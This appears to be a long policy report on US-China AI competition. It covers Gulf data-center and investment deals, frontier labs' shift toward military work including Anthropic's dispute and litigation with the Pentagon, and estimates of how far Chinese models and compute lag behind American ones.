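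Three months later Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. AJOT's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in UAE's G42 in pivot from China* reports that, in negotiations behind the deal, G42 agreed with the US government to divest from China and move to American technology. According to ThePrint's summary of a New York Times account, G42 would remove Chinese equipment from its operations and stop using Huawei's telecom equipment. Microsoft's Brad Smith took a seat on G42's board. The two companies also signed a binding agreement on security and compliance, which Microsoft said they had developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

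GZERO Media's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates* cites reporting that the Biden administration "largely orchestrated" the Microsoft deal. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) gives the official reason, that the deal removed Huawei.

The deal shows that an Emirati company was willing to build on Chinese equipment and that an American offer could get it to stop. Microsoft's money was only part of G42's incentive. The company also faced a possible blacklisting, which could have cut it off from American chips. Washington's position was strong because it could withhold those chips and China had nothing as good to sell.

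The warning that a Gulf state will turn to China if America says no is plausible for telecom networks, where Huawei was already the supplier, but much less so for the most advanced AI chips, which Chinese labs can't get enough of for themselves. Defenders of the deals can reply that Chinese chips will improve, and that a country that has spent ten years building on American systems will be slow to switch. This is a good reason to sell to the Gulf at some point, but it also means the United States has time to bargain hard first.

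### Stargate UAE

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, and the two governments announced a 5 GW AI data center campus there, the largest outside the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 is to build the campus on ten square miles and operate it with American companies. Nuclear, solar and gas plants would power it. Zanon writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) that at full capacity the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

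A week later, OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the campus. OpenAI and Oracle will operate it with Nvidia's GB300 systems, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025). G42 pays for the buildings. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* reports that the partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026 but had not settled plans for the rest.

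Washington agreed in outline to let the UAE import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers. It also promised "stringent measures to prevent diversion", the transfer of chips to China or other barred users. Only large American cloud companies and approved providers were to have the computing power, and the two governments would work on better ways to verify those companies' and providers' customers.

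OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* doesn't mention China, although OpenAI had warned the White House two months earlier about countries adopting Chinese AI. It presents the project as "rooted in democratic values" and as the start of a "democratically powered AI network". OpenAI stood to gain a data center in buildings that someone else would pay for, Emirati money for its American sites, and a national market, since the UAE was to be the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide.

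Saudi Arabia has plans on a similar scale. Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, intends to build more than 6 GW and in September 2026 was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026).

### Within range of Iran

The agreements rested on the assumption that the Gulf was safe for expensive hardware. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted six months later. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target and purporting to show its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops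 and which Iran has also attacked.

*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites six people familiar with the project who told Reuters that the UAE was quietly redesigning the campus. The country will probably build a network of data centers in several places, some underground, instead of one campus. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The new plans also include drone interceptors and electronic jamming. Reuters could not establish how the changes would affect the cost or schedule. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned, and OpenAI reported "good progress".

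Work on the first phase continued through the war. By early December 2026, G42's data center company had finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Those 200 megawatts are 4 percent of the planned 5 gigawatts. OpenAI already had about three times as much running at Abilene, Texas, in April, although that site was started earlier.

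Defenders of the Gulf projects point out that the US has limited electricity, and the waits for grid connections and gas permits in Texas support this. So far, though, building in the Gulf hasn't been obviously faster. Data centers there also need their own air defenses, which weakens the argument that they make an American lead more secure.

### Chips without licenses

In July 2026 the Commerce Department made it much easier to get advanced AI chips in the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) removes the license requirement for Emirati government agencies, G42, the related company Core42, and eight American companies operating in the UAE. The eight include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI but not Anthropic. The exemptions for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027. To keep them, the two firms must either become American companies by then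 or apply again. The rule doesn't define what becoming an American company means.

The department explained the rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there of more than $1 trillion, but did not mention competition with China. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* described the chips as a reward. This weakens the first defense in practice, because if the UAE gets chips for helping in one conflict, Washington will find it harder to withhold them over Emirati ties to China.

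Freifeld (2026) reported in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is now the only country in its export category that doesn't belong to any multilateral export control regime. Licenses for G42 had been contentious inside the government, partly because G42 might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld there would no longer be room for that debate.

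Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the rule ignored reported concerns about chips reaching China. She also said that the royal behind both G42 and the investment firm MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to the Trump family. MGX had used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), and the Commerce Department now promises to look favorably on MGX's own applications for chips. These connections are a good reason not to take the government's word that the risk is small, though they aren't evidence that any chips have gone to China.

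Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported that Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the rule would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate". His company is one of the main beneficiaries, so his argument is weak evidence. The department has a better reply, which is that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and that Chinese-owned companies there still need licenses.

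### Amodei's message to his staff

Anthropic had been more wary of the Gulf than its competitors. In 2024 it refused Saudi money, and Dario Amodei cited national security (Futurism, *So Much for Ethical AI*). In July 2025 he told employees on Slack that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar after all. WIRED obtained the message and published parts of it.

"I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are," he wrote, according to The American Bazaar. He estimated that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in available capital and argued that Anthropic needed access to it to stay on the frontier. He conceded that taking it would enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside". But he thought it was hard to run a business on the principle that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success", as The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian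 regimes to secure AI funding* reports.

Amodei distinguished between selling a purely financial stake and building large data centers in the region, which he still opposed. The distinction is real, because a shareholder without a board seat can't switch off a data center, inspect its hardware or rent it to somebody else, while the host government might be able to do all three. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies depended on controlling the supply of chips, and he could take Emirati money without giving up that part of the plan. But he had also written that democracies had to set the terms on which powerful AI came into the world, and he was now proposing to share its profits with governments that aren't democracies.

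*Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) called Anthropic's decision a reversal. Amodei's message was more candid than most corporate statements about the Gulf, but he wrote it for employees, and it became public only through a leak.

In September 2025 Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, as a significant investor in a $13 billion funding round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) noted that the company had not previously taken money from Middle Eastern state funds. In February 2026 MGX joined Anthropic's $30 billion round, according to *Abu Dhabi's MGX participates in Anthropic's $30 billion Series G funding* (Combs, 2026). MGX had already invested in OpenAI and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM, so it now owns part of three competing American labs.

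### Whether Anthropic needed the money

Amodei's case depends on how much Anthropic could have raised elsewhere. Qatar was one of more than fifteen significant investors in the 2025 round, and three American firms led it. MGX was more prominent in 2026, but it was again one of several investors. Others might have taken up the Gulf funds' shares, perhaps at a lower price. In that case, refusing the money would mostly have left Anthropic's existing owners with a slightly smaller stake in the company. Amodei couldn't have known this in July 2025, though, and American capital does have limits. Lenders had refused to back OpenAI's own data centers.

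Even if Anthropic needed the money to stay at the frontier, it doesn't follow that the United States needed it to stay ahead of China. Without the money, Anthropic might have fallen behind OpenAI or Google, which are also American. Anthropic could answer that its being at the frontier matters for safety, because it would use that position more carefully than they would. That may be true, but it is an argument about which American lab should lead.

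If MGX funds three rivals, none of them gains much on the others, but any one that refused would lose ground. A rule that applied to all American labs would remove that disadvantage, much as Amodei had argued about safety legislation. The main drawback would be less money for American AI as a whole, and possibly more for Chinese labs if the Gulf funds invested there instead.

### Diversion, leverage and autocratic partners

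A financial stake in Anthropic creates almost no risk of chip diversion because it moves no chips, whereas Stargate UAE puts them in the Emirates. Hardware would be hard to remove from a building that OpenAI and Oracle run, but a Chinese company doesn't need to possess chips if it can rent time on them from abroad. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports critics' fear that G42's computing power could end up rented to Beijing. The 2025 terms require checks on customers. However, the 2026 exemption covers G42 as a company, not just the campus, and it controls who receives the chips without setting new rules on who may rent them.

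If Stargate UAE fits as much computing into each megawatt as Epoch AI expects at OpenAI's American sites, its first 200 megawatts will provide as much computing as about 440,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the American sites will get newer hardware. Even if it is half that, a quarter of this first phase would roughly match the 50,000 chips that Amodei thought DeepSeek had in January 2025. That wouldn't close a ninefold American advantage in compute, but it would substantially help one Chinese lab.

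Both kinds of deal give Gulf governments leverage. The UAE can make demands as the host of a data center, and an investor can make them before the next funding round, even if it has no formal power over the company. Washington has leverage too, since data centers need new chips every few years and G42's exemption soon runs out. But Washington can use this leverage only if an administration is willing to refuse a military partner with $1 trillion invested in the United States.

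OpenAI is the lab most exposed to the Gulf. Its Emirati partners are building its data center, and MGX has invested in both the company and Stargate. Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI also signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and sovereign investors in the autumn of 2026. Funds in the region were reportedly discussing investing in its next round, which could be worth $20 billion to $30 billion.

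These partners are autocracies, but whether that matters depends on the purpose of the lead. If the aim is only to keep China from getting ahead, working with an autocratic ally is consistent with it, and the United States has had many such allies. The UAE's break with Huawei also looks much like the bargain Amodei proposed offering other countries in his coalition plan. But OpenAI claims more than that when it calls its network "democratically powered". The network's first foreign site is in a hereditary monarchy, and the company building it answers to that monarchy's national security adviser.

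## 2018–2026: AI labs take up military work

Only some of the labs mentioned China when they loosened their rules on military work, even though competition with China should justify that work more easily than building data centers or taking Gulf money, since armies exist to deal with hostile states. Anthropic, which has made the fullest case for staying ahead of China, refused part of what the Pentagon wanted.

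### Old rules and new ones

In the spring of 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop work on Project Maven, its Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, because they didn't want Google to build technology for war. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to look at and was not for offensive use. It still decided not to renew the contract, and the protest led it to promise that June not to pursue AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The promise allowed other military work, and in 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

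Companies that sold mainly to the government were less hesitant, and they cited China. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir, which makes data software for armed forces, also pushed for a larger military AI budget. The Pentagon's annual budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts.

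The frontier labs followed. OpenAI changed its wording (The Intercept, 2024), and Google removed language on weapons from its AI principles (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025).

| Company | Old rule | New rule | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | No using the service to harm people or to "develop or use weapons" | Clarity and cybersecurity work, with neither China nor democracy named |
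| Meta, November 2024 | No military use of Llama | An exception for US defense agencies and their contractors | Competition with China, by name |
| Google, February 2025 | Weapons listed under "AI applications we will not pursue" | "Appropriate human oversight" and due diligence | Democracies should lead, with China not named |
| Anthropic, by January 2026 | Standard limits for commercial customers | Foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations allowed, two uses still barred | "Autocratic adversaries", with China and Russia named |

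OpenAI gave the thinnest explanation. A spokesperson quoted by Verdict pointed to work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on securing open-source software, which OpenAI's old ban on military use might have covered. OpenAI could have allowed that work by adding an exception for defensive cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems*, another spokesperson would not say whether the remaining ban on harming others ruled out military use. By December 2024 OpenAI was working with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defenses against drones, and their joint announcement did cite the race with China.

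Google barely acknowledged its own change, as Senator Ed Markey complained in his *Letter to Google on AI Principles Revisions*. The company could already sell cloud computing to the Pentagon, and a general call for democracies to lead doesn't explain why it also needed the freedom to work on weapons and surveillance.

Anthropic worked with the military through partners, chiefly Palantir. In July 2025 it also won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon made similar agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI at about the same time. Amodei has justified Anthropic's military work by saying that the US must defend itself against "autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia" (Ma, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*,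 2026).

### What is known about Chinese military AI

Public evidence shows that the Chinese military wants to use language models, but it reveals much less about how well they work. In November 2024 Reuters described a paper by Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, who had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a chatbot tuned to gather intelligence and answer military questions. They reported that it was about 90 percent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or whether ChatBIT had entered service. Meta replied that its terms forbade military use and that one outdated model hardly mattered.

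Days later Meta opened Llama to American defense agencies. Chinese military researchers had used Llama despite Meta's ban on military use, while armies that respected the ban had gone without it. That is a fair reason to lift the ban for Americans, but also a reason to doubt whether Meta should publish its models' parameters at all, since it cannot take them back.

The evidence from 2025 mostly concerns DeepSeek. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a military vehicle that it said could use DeepSeek to support combat missions without a driver. Reuters found a dozen Chinese army tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models, though it could not confirm that all the products it had come across existed. The drone-swarm projects that Anthropic cited in its *2028* paper are part of the same evidence. Armies and manufacturers use tenders and trade shows to describe what they hope for,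 so this evidence probably overstates what Chinese units can do now, although the omission of any secret programs would have the opposite effect.

Hacking is better documented as an actual use. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had shut down Chinese Communist Party-sponsored cyberattacks that tried to abuse Claude. Anthropic has an interest in warning about China, but a company gains little by admitting that spies used its product. Because the attackers used an American model, the most direct remedy was for Anthropic to guard Claude better.

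This evidence is enough reason for American commanders to plan for an opponent that uses AI, but it doesn't establish that Chinese forces are ahead or that they have given up human control of their weapons.

### The uses Anthropic refused

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

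Amodei had different concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI can now assemble those records into a picture of anyone's life. In his view, the law did not yet address this, so a promise to obey it was not enough. He was closer to the Pentagon on weapons. He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but thought current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He offered to help make them more reliable, and by his account the Pentagon did not accept.

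Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24, 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, then gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

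Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation, which reached Anthropic on March 4, was narrower and covered national security systems. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, who called Anthropic an unacceptable threat. On the morning the letter arrived, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their latest contract draft.

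Michael did have a serious operational complaint. He said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line, and no commander would want to wait for a software company's answer. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record connected such questions with the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Amodei had assured the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

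### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the talks failed, OpenAI made a deal that let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI still listed three red lines: its technology was not to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a social credit system. The first two are very close to what Anthropic had asked for.

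OpenAI relied on technology to protect its limits. It explained in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI would operate and update. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon was running. On paper, OpenAI kept more power to interfere in an operation than Anthropic had, so fear of interference was probably not the only reason the Pentagon accepted OpenAI and blacklisted Anthropic.

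The word "lawful" was the weak point in OpenAI's deal. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’* that OpenAI claimed to have made clear that domestic surveillance was illegal under existing law. But the government has often treated buying Americans' data in bulk as legal, which was Amodei's worry. OpenAI later conceded that the deal had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and negotiated further restrictions on intelligence agencies.

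Many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's red lines. In March, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Their position was milder than that of the Maven protesters, who wanted Google to stay out of military work altogether. Anthropic's red lines allow most military work, and Amodei estimated that the company accepted 98 or 99 percent of the Pentagon's uses.

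OpenAI answered objections by saying it wanted "the people defending the United States to have the best tools". Altman added, in an apparent reference to Anthropic, that it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. He has a point, since voters elected the president and not Amodei, but a company that declines to sell a product for one purpose has not obviously abandoned democratic norms. Amodei also agrees that private companies can't settle these questions for long and wants Congress to do it. He had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo, and later apologized for the memo's tone.

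### Two courts

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. It won the California case on August 27, 2026. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The judge found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had no real reason to expect sabotage. While both restrictions were in force, the Pentagon had granted the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The government was also still discussing work with the company on Anthropic's Mythos, a model for finding software vulnerabilities.

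The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 law that covers the risk of "any person" manipulating a product to deny its function, and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. The majority reasoned that even if Anthropic had no kill switch, it trains every new version of Claude, and the Pentagon can't use old versions forever. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned that any replacement supplier would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and being designated a threat.

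On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree, since it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. According to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other models by September and expected to finish that month. Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government are better. Reuters' *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026) reported signs of improvement in early September.

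### Which uses China can justify

Competition with China gives the Pentagon a reason to want good models for intelligence, planning and cyber defense, and Anthropic was supplying them. The two uses Anthropic refused need separate arguments.

Competition with China is a weak argument for mass surveillance of Americans. Searching everyone's data might find some of the Chinese spies who operate in the United States, but Anthropic already allowed lawful counterintelligence, so the Pentagon would have to show that it needed to surveil everyone else as well. In arguing for an American lead, the labs also assume that the US government is less likely than China's to use AI against its own citizens, and limits on domestic surveillance help keep that assumption true.

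Autonomous weapons are much harder to rule out. In a war with China, jamming could cut drones off from their operators, and a drone that could pick its own targets would keep fighting. If Chinese forces had such weapons and American forces did not, that could matter a great deal. But an unreliable weapon would be little help, and Amodei's objection was about reliability. The Pentagon could have answered it with test results. The OpenAI deal doesn't provide this capability either, because its models run only in the cloud and a drone that has lost its connection can't use them. OpenAI said it kept its models off devices such as drones partly because they might end up in autonomous weapons.

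The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement (WFMD). If that was true, Anthropic's limits on these two uses did not block anything the military wanted to do at the time, and the dispute was about who gets to set limits. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche described it that way in April, writing that military authority belongs to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses leaves the military unsure what it can rely on. This is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, which Amodei had repeatedly offered to let the Pentagon do, but it is not specific to China and would apply equally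 to a war with Iran.

Hegseth's penalty went beyond switching suppliers. Amodei told CBS that the designation's effect would be "fairly small", but within two weeks Anthropic's lawyers were presenting evidence that the company could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. If Hegseth's original order had stood, chipmakers and cloud companies with military contracts could not have dealt with Anthropic, and it could hardly have trained another frontier model. An official mainly concerned with the American lead over China would have had good reason not to issue that order.

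## 2023–2026: How far Chinese AI has been behind

A safety review or a voluntary slowdown is riskier for the United States if Chinese labs are a few months behind than if they are two years behind. Researchers usually measure this capability gap by counting the months between the release of the best Chinese model and the release of the first American model that performed as well.

### Counting the months

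No single test covers everything a model can do, so researchers combine many tests into one scale. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, adapts a method that psychologists use for exams. It treats each model as a student with some ability, θ, and each task as a question with some difficulty, δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

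P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On its published scale, a model with 400 more points than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. When CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, the model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time.

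Epoch AI uses a similar method for its Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese score and counts back to when the leading American model was last at or below that level. By this measure, the gap averaged seven months through 2025 and ranged from four to 14 months.

DeepSeek's R1, for example, came out on January 20, 2025, and scores 139.3 on the index. In Epoch AI's list of leading American models, o1-mini, from September 12, 2024, scores 136.6, and the full o1, from December 17, scores 142.7. R1 therefore outscored a model released 130 days earlier but not one released 34 days earlier, which puts it between one and four months behind. The longer figure is consistent with Epoch's minimum of four months. Even this range is too precise, because the error margins for R1 and o1 overlap slightly.

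Human preference rankings, such as Arena's, are based on people comparing the output of competing models and picking the one they like better. This rewards a model for being pleasant to use, which isn't the same as being able to do harder things.

### From GPT-4 to Kimi K3

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it on Epoch's index until May 2024, 14 months later. DeepSeek's R1 cut the lag sharply, but in unusual circumstances. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* credits DeepSeek with adopting the approach to reasoning in OpenAI's o1 faster than many American companies did.

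The lag then grew again. Kimi K2, which the Beijing startup Moonshot released in July 2025, scored only a point above R1. A Qwen model from Alibaba did much better that month, scoring 145.3, which put it three to four months behind American models. But the later Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2 did no better than Qwen, while the best American score rose from about 147 to 154. By late December, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released in April.

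A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases something better, and then it drops at once. An estimate made in the week of a big Chinese release will therefore be unusually low.

In April 2026 CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2, released in June, level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On July 16 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding ranking. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI".

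*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the independent blogger scaling01 (2026), gives two very different estimates of how far Kimi K3 was behind. On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, K3 came between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which were 49 and 37 days old. On a preliminary score that scaling01 calculated with Epoch's method, K3 fell between two OpenAI models that were four to five months old. Interconnects suggested a gap of three to five months, while thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months and probably six.

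| Best Chinese model | Date | Months behind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to pass GPT-4 | May 2024 | 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 1 to 4 | Calculated from Epoch's scores |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | 3 to 4 | Calculated from Epoch's scores |
| Several, none past o3 | December 2025 | 8 to 9 | Calculated from Epoch's scores |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6 | CAISI |
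| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 | Artificial Analysis index, via scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Epoch's method, via scaling01 |

By December 2026 K3 was nearly five months old, so Chinese labs needed newer models just to keep the lag from growing. Another measure of the lag is how long they take to match the best American model of a given date. Extending the trend lines, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Mythos Preview around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic gave partners access to it. The fastest-improving Chinese labs might match it by the end of 2026.

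### Why the estimates disagree

The two indexes give different results for K3 mainly because they contain different tests. By scaling01's count, short programming problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at both. It is worse at advanced mathematics, where Epoch's early results put it behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if the Artificial Analysis trend continued, but never if the Epoch trend did.

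Developers choose which results to publish and can train for well-known tests. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro two months behind. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 91. But on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus scored 60. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, so it has a stake in the results. But it committed to its set of tests in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA result to check that it was running the model properly.

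Distillation can also make a model look stronger on some tests than it is in general, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers may match it on similar questions but do worse on unfamiliar ones. In thezvi's judgment, K3 is "somewhat distilled", though nobody outside Moonshot knows how much this helped. The measured lag still describes what people can do with K3, but it is a poorer guide to how fast Moonshot would progress without American models to learn from.

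Public comparisons leave out models that labs haven't released. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before its partners did. Chinese labs may also have better models than they have released, and Anthropic says they seem to be moving away from publishing their best ones. But the models that Anthropic and other American labs withheld in 2026 were well ahead of any public Chinese model.

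Cost also matters if the lead means worldwide adoption, because a cheap model that is six months behind could then be a bigger threat than an expensive one that is level. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, its closest American equivalent, on problems that both could solve. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. Axios put K3's cost 40 percent below Opus 4.8's. However, Moonshot's published scores come from running K3 at maximum effort, and thezvi points out that this usually takes many more tokens, the pieces of text that users pay for.

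If the lead means military or intelligence advantage, a few specific abilities matter more than the average score. In July the British and American testing institutes examined K3's hacking skills. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never took full control of a target in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's code engine, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

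That gap is much larger than the one in the front-end coding rankings. Even so, K3 completed the whole attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of its ten tries. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result shows a danger to small, badly protected organizations more than to the Pentagon. The gap in these skills may be shrinking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute had earlier put open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

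### The gap in chips

The gap in compute, about ninefold by Parrack's estimate, is wider and easier to see. Anthropic's *2028* paper cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This would not require Huawei's output to fall, since the ratio would also halve if Nvidia's output doubled and Huawei's stayed the same. The projections are based on plans rather than deliveries, and they leave out other chipmakers on both sides, including Google and Amazon.

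China has about a ninth of America's compute, even though Huawei produces only a twenty-fifth as much as Nvidia. One reason is that Chinese labs also use American chips. Some bought them legally, either before a rule changed or in versions Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. Others got them from smugglers, and Dario Amodei believed that some of DeepSeek's 50,000 chips were smuggled. Labs can also rent computing abroad, which may not appear in China's total. Smuggled chips are hard to count and cloud companies rarely name their customers, so the nine-to-one ratio probably overstates the gap between the best-connected Chinese labs and their American rivals. Parrack estimates that the ratio for leading labs is only 3.5 to one.

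Anthropic cites another study's estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China. That is a little above Parrack's current figure, though the two estimates may count different things. Looser controls could change the ratio more, cutting the US advantage in new compute to about twofold, according to an estimate Scott Alexander used.

### Whether export controls slowed China

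Anthropic argues that export controls have been "incredibly successful". Its best evidence is that Chinese executives say the chip shortage is a main limit on their progress. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company described the effect of getting restricted American chips as "huge, really huge". These executives know their own operations and have little to gain from telling the US government that its policy works, though they may like having an outside reason for being behind.

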